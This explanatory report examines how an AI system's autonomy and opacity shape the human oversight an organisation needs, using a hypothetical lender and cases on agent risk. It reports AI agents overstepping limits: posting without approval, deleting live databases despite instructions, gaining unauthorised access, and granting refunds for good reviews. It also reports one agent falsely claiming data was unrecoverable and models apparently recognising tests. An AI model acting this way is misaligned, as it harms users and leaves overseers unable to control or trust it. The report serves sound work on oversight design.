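# How an AI system's autonomy and opacity change the human oversight an organisation needs

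## What do autonomy, opacity and human oversight mean?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the arrangements that let people monitor an AI system and question, correct, override or stop it. Lenders, hospitals, employers and public agencies use AI systems to sort applications, recommend decisions and, increasingly, carry out the work itself. Governments advise these organisations to keep people in control of the systems. The amount and kind of oversight a system needs depend partly on its autonomy and opacity. Autonomy is the degree to which a system chooses how to pursue a goal and acts without a person's approval. Opacity is the degree to which people cannot tell how a system reached its output. *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025), from Australia's National Artificial Intelligence Centre, lists the two separately among the attributes that can raise a system's risk.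 An organisation should ask separately whether the system's workings are opaque to its developer, its users or the people it affects, and whether it operates without meaningful human involvement.

### A lender with three systems

Imagine a consumer lender that runs three systems.

System A is an affordability check. The lender's staff wrote its rules, which fit on two pages. Under one rule, A refuses any application where debt repayments, including the new loan, would take more than 40 per cent of the applicant's income after tax. A applies the rules and sends the refusal without anyone reviewing it first.

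Applications that pass A go to system B, a credit model that the lender bought from an outside firm. B takes in about 300 facts about the applicant and returns an estimated chance of default and a recommendation to lend or refuse. A loan officer then decides. Neither the officer nor the lender's managers can follow how B gets from the facts to its estimate.

System C deals with borrowers in hardship, such as people who cannot meet their payments because they have lost a job or fallen ill. It is an AI agent, meaning an AI system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools that affect other systems. C reads the borrower's message, looks up the account, works out a new repayment plan, enters it in the loan system and writes back. It runs on a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The lender rents this model from an AI company. Staff can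 watch C's work and shut it down, but C acts without their prior approval.

### Autonomy and range of actions

The definition of autonomy combines choice of means with freedom from approval, and a system can have one without the other. System A follows fixed steps, so it has no choice of means, but it needs nobody's approval. Such systems are common, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, the data protection authority for the EU's institutions, notes in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that automated decision-making can run on predefined rules without AI. System C has both freedoms. System B has little of either, because its number changes nothing until an officer acts on it.

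Autonomy is also distinct from a system's range of actions, which is what its tools, data access and permissions allow it to do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) illustrates the difference with an agent whose only tool is a calculator. It can do almost nothing, but if it runs all day in the background without supervision, its autonomy is high. An agent with many tools has less autonomy if it regularly stops to ask its user for feedback. The paper's term for the range of actions is "agency"; Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, calls it the "action-space" in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The lender can therefore restrain C either by withdrawing its permission to suspend payments or by leaving the permission in place and making C ask first.

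Feng and colleagues divide autonomy into five levels and name each after the role it leaves to the user. The right-hand column below applies their scheme to the lender.

| Level | Role of the person | Who does what | System C at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The person plans and directs. The agent helps on request and carries out its own suggestions only after approval. | A case worker handles the request and asks C to summarise the account. |
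| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and do the work. The person can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time. | C calculates options while the case worker phones the borrower. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for expertise and preferences. The person can pause it and request changes, but may be unable to take over. | C drafts a plan, asks the case worker how likely the borrower is to find work soon, and revises it. |
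| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the person only when it is stuck, lacks credentials or needs a sign-off on a consequential action. | C changes plans itself but waits for a sign-off before it suspends payments. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent makes every decision. The person can read its activity logs and use an emergency off-switch. | C as the lender now runs it. |

Before an organisation can use this scale, it needs to adjust whose role the scale describes. Feng and colleagues define the "user" as whoever issues the initial request, which may even be another AI agent. At the lender, the borrower makes the request but the staff supervise, so the staff's role is the one that matters for oversight.

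The scheme's main claim is that autonomy is a design decision. Feng and colleagues take one agent, with the same model, tools and task (a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States), and describe how it would behave at each level. At level 4 it picks a format for the report and asks the user to confirm it, whereas at level 3 it might first ask what the user wants from the report. A very capable agent can thus run at level 1, and a weak one at level 5 if its task is simple enough. Their proposed way of measuring autonomy does not quite fit this claim. A tester starts the agent with no human help, adds help until the agent reaches a pass mark, and assigns a level based on the help it needed. This measures what the agent can manage alone, but the oversight an organisation needs depends on what its own settings let the agent do alone.

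The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the five levels above, traces graded scales of this kind back to an older ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. Level numbers and role names do not mean the same thing on every scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, includes a scale on which the AI is the "consultant", at level 2, and contributes only when a person calls on it. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the consultant is the human, at level 3, and the agent leads. Another scale in the compendium runs from a single automated task to all tasks without oversight, so it mixes the range of the AI's actions with its autonomy. An organisation therefore learns very little when a vendor describes a product as "level 3" without naming the scale.

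A system's level of autonomy can also be higher in practice than on paper. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, began to use a tool called HART, which classified suspects as having a low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision about custody or rehabilitation, but according to the EDPS they frequently followed the tool's recommendation. This raised a concern about automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output when other evidence, or one's own judgement, should have led to a challenge. The EDPS advises organisations to treat a system as if it operated autonomously when staff rely heavily on its recommendations. This could happen with B even if nobody at the lender changed its settings.

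### Three sources of opacity

In 2016 Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, distinguished three sources of opacity in the article *How the Machine "Thinks"*. The first is secrecy, when a company or state keeps a system's workings to itself. The second is lack of expertise, since most people cannot read code or statistical models. The third is the complexity of learned models, which even a specialist with full access may be unable to understand.

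B is opaque in all of these ways. Its vendor treats the model as a trade secret, the loan officers have no training in statistics, and the model is complex. These kinds of opacity call for different remedies. A better contract might oblige the vendor to disclose the model, and the lender could hire someone able to read it, but neither step would make the model simpler. Opacity also depends on who is looking. The staff who wrote A's rules can see how it works, but an applicant who has never seen the rules cannot.

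A learned model is harder to read than written rules because nobody writes down its logic. In traditional software, as the National Artificial Intelligence Centre explains, developers specify all the logic that governs the system's behaviour. Developers of a learned model instead define an objective, choose a dataset and run an algorithm that produces a model to meet the objective.

Suppose B consists of 800 small decision trees. Each tree is a short chain of yes-or-no questions about the applicant (is income above a certain figure? has the applicant moved house in the past year?) and ends in a number. B's score for an applicant *x* is the sum of these numbers, T₁(*x*) + T₂(*x*) + … + T₈₀₀(*x*), which a standard formula turns into a chance of default. A training program built the trees from records of past loans, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. An auditor could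 read any one tree in a minute. But income appears in hundreds of them, alongside different questions each time, so a higher income may improve one applicant's score and leave another's unchanged. No explanation of why B refused an applicant is both faithful to the sum and short enough to use.

B is hard to read more because it is large and its factors interact than because it learned from data. Software can also fit a ten-factor scorecard to the same loan records, and anyone can add up the points. The language model inside C is at the other extreme, with billions of adjustable numbers. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre describes general-purpose systems of this type as "not fully understood, even by their developers". C's log shows that it halved a borrower's instalment, but not what in the model led to a half rather than a third. B and C are both black-box systems, meaning that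 people can see the inputs and outputs, but those who rely on the system cannot follow its reasoning.

Autonomy and opacity vary independently. Of the lender's systems, A is readable and acts alone, B is opaque and only advises, and C is opaque and acts alone. The lender could also have a readable system with no autonomy by printing A's two pages of rules as a worksheet for loan officers to consult before they decide. If C needed approval for every change, it would have less autonomy, but its choices would be just as hard to explain. If the vendor published every one of B's trees, B would be less opaque, but the loan officer would still decide.

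### Forms of human oversight

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision or action before it takes effect. B works this way. With a human on the loop, the system acts by default while a person monitors it and can intervene. The lender runs C this way. The lender can also add a checkpoint to C's work, a defined point where the system must stop until a person approves the next action, while the rest of the work runs freely.

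People can also review finished cases. Someone at the lender might audit a hundred of A's refusals each month. This comes too late for those applicants unless the lender reopens their cases, but it can reveal a pattern that no single case would show, such as a rule that keeps turning away seasonal workers. The EDPS considers oversight during operation the most consequential kind, because the operator can still step in before the output takes effect. That is right for B, but A leaves no time to step in, so the lender has to oversee it through the drafting of the rules and audits.

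Writers use these labels loosely. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, borrow another term, "human in command", from 2019 EU guidelines to describe people who keep ultimate authority over a system. Their example is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI system's predictions of safety risks in a clinical trial, but under the definitions above that researcher is in the loop. They also reserve the on-the-loop arrangement for low-risk systems. This is advice about when to use the arrangement, and organisations may not follow it. The lender, for example, uses the arrangement for C even though a bad repayment plan can do a borrower real harm.

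A user who can stop a system cannot necessarily correct it. At level 5 of Feng and colleagues' scale, the user's only control is an off-switch that stops all of the agent's activity. If the lender switches C off, the plans C has already changed stay changed, and new hardship requests pile up unless staff can handle them. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre therefore recommends that organisations keep another way to carry out critical functions.

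Verification means establishing that a particular output, or a system's behaviour in general, is correct. An officer with a calculator can verify one of A's refusals against the rules, but B's recommendations have no equivalent calculation to redo. The override rate is the share of a system's outputs or proposed actions that human reviewers reject or change. If officers reject or change 6 of B's 200 recommendations in a week, the rate is 3 per cent. That figure alone doesn't show whether B was right the other 194 times or the officers had stopped checking.

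### Responsibility and risk

The provider is the organisation that develops an AI system or puts it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it in its own work or services. ("Provider" is the EU's term; Australian guidance uses "developer".) The lender is both provider and deployer of A. For B, the vendor is the provider and the lender is the deployer. The roles are harder to assign for C, because one company supplies the language model and the lender has built an agent around it.

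Accountability is the duty to explain an outcome, justify it and bear the consequences. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre holds the organisation ultimately accountable for how and where it uses AI. The EDPS warns against adding a person to the process as a way to deflect accountability.

Inherent risk is the risk a use of AI carries before an organisation applies any safeguards, such as human oversight. Residual risk is what remains afterwards. According to *Singapore*, a briefing by the law firm Baker McKenzie, the Monetary Authority of Singapore has proposed that financial institutions assess both and consider at least a system's impact, its complexity and the institution's reliance on it.

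Methods differ on whether the initial risk rating takes existing safeguards into account. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, in its *Inherent risk assessment*, tells government bodies to rate inherent risk on the assumption that existing baseline controls are already working. Suppose the lender had always required a sign-off before C suspended payments. Under the agency's method, that sign-off could count as a baseline control, and C would start with a lower rating. An assessor who sets every safeguard aside would rate C as a system that suspends payments on its own, and would then have to show how much of that risk the sign-off removes.

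## Why does greater autonomy raise the risk?

If C has to wait for a sign-off before it suspends payments, a case worker can stop a bad plan before it reaches the borrower. Without the sign-off, C makes no more mistakes, but more of them take effect. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 plans are wrong and the case worker catches 8 of them. Then 2 wrong plans reach borrowers with the sign-off, and 10 without it. The difference depends on how many errors she catches, so if she approves everything, removing the sign-off takes away very little protection.

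Autonomy also includes choosing how to do a task, which can cause errors that a fixed procedure would not produce. IMDA reasons that an agent told to use its best judgement is less predictable than one told to follow a standard procedure, and so more likely to go wrong. System A can refuse the wrong applicant only in ways that its two pages of rules allow, whereas C can come up with a plan that nobody at the lender thought to forbid.

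In March 2026, an AI agent's unapproved forum post led to a data exposure at Meta, the owner of Facebook. According to The Information, a technology news site that saw Meta's incident report, an engineer used the in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum, and the agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. Futurism reports that another employee acted on the answer, which contained inaccurate information. For almost two hours, engineers had access to sensitive company and user data that they were not authorised to see. Meta confirmed the incident and said that nobody had mishandled user data.

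No checkpoint blocked the post until the engineer had read it. With one, the engineer would have had a chance to catch the error, though they might still have missed it. The agent only posted on a forum, and the harm occurred because a person trusted the post. An organisation that looks only at what an agent's tools can change will therefore underestimate the damage the agent's advice can do.

### Errors that build up over many steps

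An agent that works unattended builds each step on the one before. If each step succeeds with probability *p* and errors are independent, a task of *t* steps finishes without error with probability *p*ᵗ. At 99 per cent reliability per step, a 50-step task has a 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 per cent, chance of finishing without error. At 99.9 per cent reliability, the chance is about 95 per cent.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates how long a task can be before the chance of finishing it without an error falls to a given level *s*. The answer is roughly ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps, where *p* is the chance of getting each step right. For an even chance of finishing without an error, that gives 69 steps at 99 per cent reliability per step and 693 at 99.9 per cent. A small gain in reliability per step therefore allows a much longer task.

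The formula assumes that reliability stays constant, that one error does not make another more likely, and that the agent never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues tested the first two assumptions with a simple task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave language models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, but even for the best, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50 per cent within 15 turns. If it had stayed 99 per cent accurate on each turn, that chance would still have been 86 per cent after 15 turns.

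To find out why, the researchers put more wrong answers into the record of earlier turns. The more errors they added, the worse the models did at turn 100. The formula therefore overestimated how well these models would do, because one mistake made the next more likely. "Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did not show this effect. The best of those tested, GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. These are 2025 models, so the experiment is better evidence of how errors build up than of how many steps a current agent can complete.

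An agent's ability to correct itself can lower the risk, if the agent notices that something is wrong. *ReflectPO* (2026) examined a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on two standard tests of agents that use tools over several turns. A second model judged the runs and found errors in 79 per cent of them on one test and 96 per cent on the other, and the agent recovered from few of these errors. Larger models may well recover more often. An agent that fails to recover may also do further harm. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata describes agents that make one wrong decision and then base further actions on it.

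Errors may also leave no visible sign. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on long editing jobs in 52 professional fields, from coding to music notation. After 20 interactions, three of the leading models of early 2026 had corrupted an average of 25 per cent of the document's content. The damage came from sparse, severe errors rather than a steady loss, so a person who glanced at a few of the versions could easily have seen nothing wrong.

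Checks during a task make errors in the result less likely. If a check catches and repairs nine in ten errors at each step of the 50-step task, the effective error rate falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and the chance of an error-free result rises from 60 to 95 per cent. A person need not do the checking. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a method that breaks a task into the smallest possible pieces and corrects errors as it goes. This works best where software can check the answer to each piece. Software can check C's arithmetic, but it is harder to check whether a borrower can live on what a repayment plan leaves them.

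### Speed, volume and delay

Suppose C handles 600 cases an hour, a fault makes it wrong in 1 per cent of them, and nobody notices for eight hours. In that time it takes 600 × 8 × 0.01 = 48 wrong actions. A clerk with the same error rate who handles six cases an hour makes 0.48 errors in eight hours, or about one every two eight-hour days. The calculation assumes a steady flow of cases, a constant error rate and no corrections during the eight hours.

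Comparing C with one clerk is slightly misleading, because the clerk does a hundredth of the work. A hundred clerks would handle the same 4,800 cases and make the same 48 errors, but their errors would mostly have different causes, and a colleague might notice one. C's errors can all come from a single fault. If C treats "on parental leave" as "unemployed", it will handle every such borrower's case wrongly until somebody finds out.

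The number of wrong actions equals the cases per hour multiplied by the error rate and the hours until someone notices. The lender may be unable to improve the error rate quickly, but it can shorten the delay. If it detects the fault after half an hour, C will have made 3 wrong decisions rather than 48. Spot checks may not find the fault that quickly. A supervisor who reads 50 of the day's cases at random has about a 40 per cent chance of seeing a wrong decision, and must then recognise the error.

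Speed also limits what a person on the loop can do. IMDA notes that agents may act too quickly for oversight to detect and stop unauthorised actions before they cause harm. It adds that continuous human approval creates other problems, including automation bias and alert fatigue, in which people stop responding to frequent warnings.

Incidents can go undetected for months even when the evidence has been recorded. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how its Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during security tests. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. Neither of the two organisations it managed to contact had noticed anything. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring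 the logs in real time would have helped it find the problem sooner.

Complaints are a poor way to detect errors that benefit the people affected. Virtuwise's *The Quiet Catastrophe*, which summarises a CNBC report, mentions a customer service agent that granted unauthorised refunds to get good reviews. Customers have little reason to report a refund they should not have had. Similarly, borrowers will complain if C halves their instalments too rarely, but probably not if it does so too often.

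### Actions that cannot be undone

Once an error has taken effect, the remaining protection is being able to reverse it. C can restore an old instalment in seconds, but it can't recall a letter a borrower has already read. In April 2026, a small company nearly lost its data permanently because of one command from a coding agent.

Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, interviewed Jeremy Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to handle reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the programming tool Cursor was doing a routine task for Crane. It was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of a system where developers can test changes safely. When its login details did not work, it deleted a storage volume to try to fix the problem.

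To do that, the agent needed an access token, a string of characters that works like a key, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, described what happened next in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway offered narrower tokens, but its set-up process did not make clear which one to pick. The agent sent the delete command to Railway's application programming interface (API), which programs use to give Railway instructions, and Railway's system carried it out at once. If someone had requested the same deletion on Railway's website, the data would have stayed recoverable for 48 hours.

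The volume had the same name in the staging and live environments, and the live database disappeared. The whole incident took nine seconds. Crane was watching from his computer, but when he began to get texts about systems going down, he still didn't know what had just happened. His customers lost access to their reservation records and new sign-ups, and 30 hours later he was still working to restore the service.

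The accounts differ on whether the agent deleted the backups. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, wrote that it deleted them along with the database. Abdelwahab says that the command made them look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps copies elsewhere in case of disasters. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), Railway restored the data, apparently in full, and told Crane so on 27 April. The loss was therefore temporary, though not because of anything the agent did.

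Several of the mechanisms were at work at once. The agent chose its own remedy without needing anyone's approval. It acted too fast for Crane, who was present, to stop it, and the API offered no way to undo the deletion. A confirmation step outside the agent's control, a token that worked only in the staging environment, or a delay before deletion would probably have prevented or shortened the outage. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to its API.

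Crane says he had configured the PocketOS agent with explicit safety instructions, but they did not stop it. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of failures, records a similar case from July 2025. An agent on the coding platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. It had received repeated instructions to make no changes. It also reportedly claimed, wrongly, that nobody could restore the data. A user who believes such a claim may not try to restore it. Replit's chief executive later announced new safeguards, including an automatic separation between development and live databases and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act (Fortune, 2025).

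In both cases, the prohibition was text that the agent could read and still disregard. IMDA advises enforcing human approval through the surrounding system where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt. At the lender, a loan system that rejects any payment suspension without a case worker's sign-off is a stronger safeguard than an instruction telling C to ask first.

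### Several agents at once

Organisations increasingly divide work among several agents, and each handover is another place where an error can pass unchecked. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) considers a simple case in which several agents each do a separate part of a job and a final program combines their results without checking them. If each of ten agents has a 1 per cent chance of error, the chance that at least one error reaches the final result is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 per cent, nearly ten times the risk from one agent. If a coordinator inspects every part and catches three errors in four, the figure falls to about 2.5 per cent.

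Those figures assume that the agents err independently and that the coordinator catches a constant share of errors. Both assumptions are doubtful if the agents and the coordinator all run on the same language model, because the coordinator may have the same blind spots as the agents it inspects.

The theoretical case for checking handovers is sound, but measurements don't yet provide a precise error multiplier to plan around. *Biological Motifs* cites reported error amplification factors of 17.2 for agents working independently and 4.4 for agents under central coordination. Under its own formula, the factor can't exceed the number of agents, so 17.2 would require at least 18, unless their errors reinforced one another or the researchers measured something slightly different. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 260 configurations and found no clear link between error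 amplification and performance after controlling for other features of the set-up.

Agents can also cause harm together when each one does what it was set up to do. IMDA gives the example of a customer support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints while a second agent, set up to protect revenue, blocks them. The lender could have the same problem if it added a collections agent. If C suspended a borrower's payments and the collections agent recorded a missed payment, the borrower would receive a reassuring message and a default notice on the same morning. Each agent might still pass every test the lender ran on it alone.

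### Likelihood multiplied by damage

IMDA lists autonomy among the factors that affect how likely a harm is, and the scope and reversibility of an agent's actions among those that affect how bad it would be. The two kinds of factor multiply, because expected damage is the likelihood that an error takes effect times the damage it does. Suppose a wrong change to a payment date costs the borrower $20 on average, and a wrong suspension costs $500. As before, 2 errors in every 1,000 cases take effect when a case worker checks, and 10 when nobody does.

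| | C may only move payment dates | C may suspend payments |
|---|---|---|
| With a sign-off | $40 per 1,000 cases | $1,000 per 1,000 cases |
| Without a sign-off | $200 per 1,000 cases | $5,000 per 1,000 cases |

Removing the sign-off multiplies the expected damage by 5, and widening the permission multiplies it by 25. Doing both multiplies it by 125. The lender can reduce the expected damage by requiring the sign-off or by narrowing the permission, and narrowing the permission may be cheaper than paying someone to check every case.

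The effects of the two factors are only roughly separate. Autonomy also increases the damage when a fast agent repeats a mistake all day before anyone sees it. A wider range of actions can also make errors more likely, since an agent that reads the open web can come across instructions that an attacker has planted there. Even so, the distinction helps to make sense of a dispute about an outage at Amazon.

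In December 2025 a cost-management tool at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, went down. The Financial Times, as relayed by Reuters, reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours and followed changes by Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding tool. Engineers had allowed Kiro to make the changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". According to The Decoder, a senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let an agent resolve an issue "without intervention" and that the outages were "entirely foreseeable". Amazon rejects this account. It blames wrongly set access permissions and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It also says that the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that a second outage in the newspaper's report never happened.

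The two explanations of the December outage are compatible. The permissions determined how much Kiro could break, and the lack of intervention meant that nobody checked its plan first. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have done the same damage. But if its description is accurate, its remedies addressed both factors. Along with other safeguards, it introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

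### When autonomy carries little risk

Organisations can use the same reasoning to identify systems that can safely run alone. Dayos, a Singapore company that sells an agent for IT support and other office work, uses the agent for its own staff's support requests. In a case study published by IMDA, Dayos says that it scored each type of request by how bad an error would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. For about 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets and status inquiries, it rated errors as minor and fully reversible. The agent handles these without an engineer. It proposes a solution, the employee who asked for help confirms it or objects, and a reviewer later audits a sample. For another 30 per cent, an engineer has to approve the agent's proposal.

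Most of the mechanisms above don't apply to password resets. The chain of steps is short, and the employee finds out at once if the new password fails. Dayos also puts access requests in this group, but that choice is open to question because staff can withdraw access that the agent granted by mistake but can't undo what somebody read in the meantime. At Meta, two hours of wrongly granted access set off a major security alert.

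Automation can also make fewer errors than the people it replaces. If staff would get 3 per cent of C's 4,800 daily cases wrong and C gets 1 per cent wrong, C makes 48 errors where they would have made 144. Adding reviewers could then make the results worse. Suppose they correct half of C's 48 errors but also wrongly change 1 per cent of the 4,752 cases it got right. They remove 24 errors and add about 48, which leaves about 72.

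A lower error rate is not enough to justify letting a system run alone, because it does not measure how bad the errors are. An agent that errs a third as often as a clerk, but does ten times the damage each time, causes more than three times the harm. The argument for autonomy is strong when the organisation has measured the system's error rate on cases like its own, tight permissions limit the worst the system can do, and someone will notice errors while they can still be reversed. System A easily meets the first two conditions. It may fail the third, because an applicant it wrongly refuses may borrow elsewhere at a higher rate before the monthly audit finds the mistake.

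## Why does opacity raise the risk?

Opacity makes a system's errors harder to foresee and to trace, and greater autonomy lets more of those errors take effect. Suppose System B, the lender's credit model, learned from past loans that customers of one loan broker rarely default. They were a safe group because the broker turned away anyone with unstable work. If the broker drops that check, B will go on giving the broker's customers good scores, and the lender will discover the problem a year later, when the loans go bad.

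On a readable scorecard, a manager would have seen points for the broker's name and could have asked what they stood for, but nothing in B's output prompted that question. B's predictions about these customers had been right for years only because of something the broker did, and nobody could have told from B's accuracy that this was luck rather than sound assessment. When the customers default, staff know that B was wrong but not which of its 300 inputs caused the error. They can't tell which other applicants the same fault affects, or whether a retrained version still has it.

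Opacity also makes it harder for applicants to challenge mistakes. If B refuses a woman because the lender has recorded her income wrongly, she needs to know the reason to point out the mistake. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre warns that AI systems may be unsuitable where the law requires a reason for a decision. It adds that reduced transparency and greater uncertainty tend to call for more careful monitoring and human oversight.

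### What testing can establish

The lender can test a system without understanding it, but the tests support a weaker conclusion than people tend to expect. Suppose it tests C, the hardship agent, on *n* cases and counts a failure whenever a repayment plan leaves the borrower too little for rent and food. If C's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent tests all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If they all do, the 95 per cent upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance drops to 5 per cent. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

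After 3,000 clean tests, the bound is one in a thousand, so the lender can't rule out about 1,000 failures in a million decisions. The true rate may be much lower, but the tests don't show that. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million clean tests. One failure among the 3,000 would raise the bound to roughly 1,600 in a million.

The bound for a particular group of borrowers can be far higher than the overall bound. If 60 of the 3,000 test cases concern seasonal workers, the bound for that group is 3/60, or 5 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If the lender made its 3,000 cases by rewording 100 real letters 30 times each, it has closer to 100 independent tests, and the bound is about 3 per cent.

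Tests must also resemble real use, which is harder to arrange for a language model than for a credit model. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. On a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the tool's output suggested 16 per cent of the time that Claude had registered the situation as a test, although Claude never wrote this down. The figure was 26 per cent on a popular coding benchmark and below 1 per cent in real conversations. The tool makes mistakes, and the figures don't show that Claude behaved differently as a result, but a deployer can't assume that good behaviour in tests will carry over to real use. A language model that passes a test once may also fail it later because, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out, it can give different outputs for identical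 inputs.

The bound no longer holds when conditions change, for example in a recession or after an update to C's language model. Being able to read a system helps most at such times. The staff who wrote System A's rules can work out what A will do with any applicant, including one unlike anybody in the lender's records, so they can find a bad rule before it is applied to a real case. For B and C, the lender has evidence only about cases like the ones it has tried.

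### Explanations after the fact

Software can produce an explanation for a black-box model without examining its internal workings. The usual approach is feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the prediction. LIME varies the inputs slightly, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. SHAP, another common method, adds the inputs one at a time, measures how far each moves the prediction, and averages the results over every possible order. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes both as simple models that predict how the complicated model behaves near a given input.

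An attribution can mislead even when it contains no errors. Suppose B estimates a 15 per cent chance of default for an applicant with a low income and a recent house move. For otherwise identical applicants, it estimates 6 per cent with the low income alone, 5 per cent with the move alone and 4 per cent with neither. The low income therefore raises the estimate by 2 points if it is added first and by 10 if it is added after the move. SHAP averages these and attributes 6 points to income. It attributes the remaining 5 points of the 11-point difference to the move. An applicant who reads that her income added 6 points would expect a higher income to lower her risk to 9 per cent, but it would lower it to 5. The attribution also doesn't show that each feature has little effect without the other.

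The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin criticises such methods more broadly. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that an explanation can't agree with the model everywhere, because one that did could replace the model. An explanation that agrees 90 per cent of the time is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, and the user doesn't know which ones.

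A simple model can match an opaque system's outputs without using the same factors. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simpler model that included race, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a simple model that includes race can imitate one that doesn't.

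Explanations can also leave out too much. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most affected a classifier's output. Rudin reproduces two such maps for one photograph of a dog, and the one showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the one showing the evidence for "transverse flute".

Rudin's objection to explanations that are wrong a tenth of the time is too strict for some purposes. The lender can still use such attributions to look for leads, such as a surprising weight on one broker's name, provided that somebody checks them. It can't safely copy the same output into a refusal letter as the reason. Researchers have separately studied, with real reviewers, whether explanations help people catch a model's errors.

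### The case for readable models

Rudin recommends building models that people can read for high-stakes decisions, instead of trying to explain black boxes. Simple and complex methods often perform about equally well on structured data with meaningful features, so Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are less accurate in these cases. For example, a rule list that uses only age and the number of past crimes predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

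Being able to read a model can help people make it more accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms that Rudin's team tried differed in accuracy by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. The team made larger gains by reading the models, which exposed problems in the data and false assumptions about where it came from.

Simpler models also give people fewer chances to make mistakes. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, the chance of at least one error is about 73 per cent for 130 entries (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) and 95 per cent for B's 300 inputs. People can also combine a readable score with facts that the model lacks. COMPAS doesn't consider how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Similarly, a loan officer who hears that an applicant starts a better job next month can't tell how far B's inputs already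 reflect the change.

One reply is that small differences in accuracy add up. If B gets 8.0 per cent of 20,000 decisions a year wrong and a scorecard gets 8.3 per cent wrong, the scorecard makes 60 more mistakes. The New York project suggests that the lender might avoid those 60 mistakes by reading the scorecard and correcting it, but it could only confirm this with a trial on its own records. Another reply is that applicants can game rules they can read. They could also game B to some extent by trial and error, and some gaming is welcome, such as paying off a debt before applying.

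The most serious objection is that no readable model exists for some tasks. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) questions whether a high-stakes decision ever truly needs a black box. That position was easier to defend when most of the decisions were risk scores. No scorecard can read a letter from a borrower who has lost her job, work out what she can afford and write back. Rudin's case is therefore strong against B, and the lender should have fitted a scorecard and compared it with B before buying. Against C, it is an argument for leaving the work to people, or for having C collect the facts while a readable rule sets the instalment.

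### Are human experts black boxes too?

The philosopher Alex John London raised a more general objection in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors often can't explain why a treatment works. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked, and they rely on clinical judgement that they can't fully put into words. Evidence that a treatment works justifies its use. London concludes that where causal knowledge is incomplete, validating a system's accuracy can matter more than explaining how the system works.

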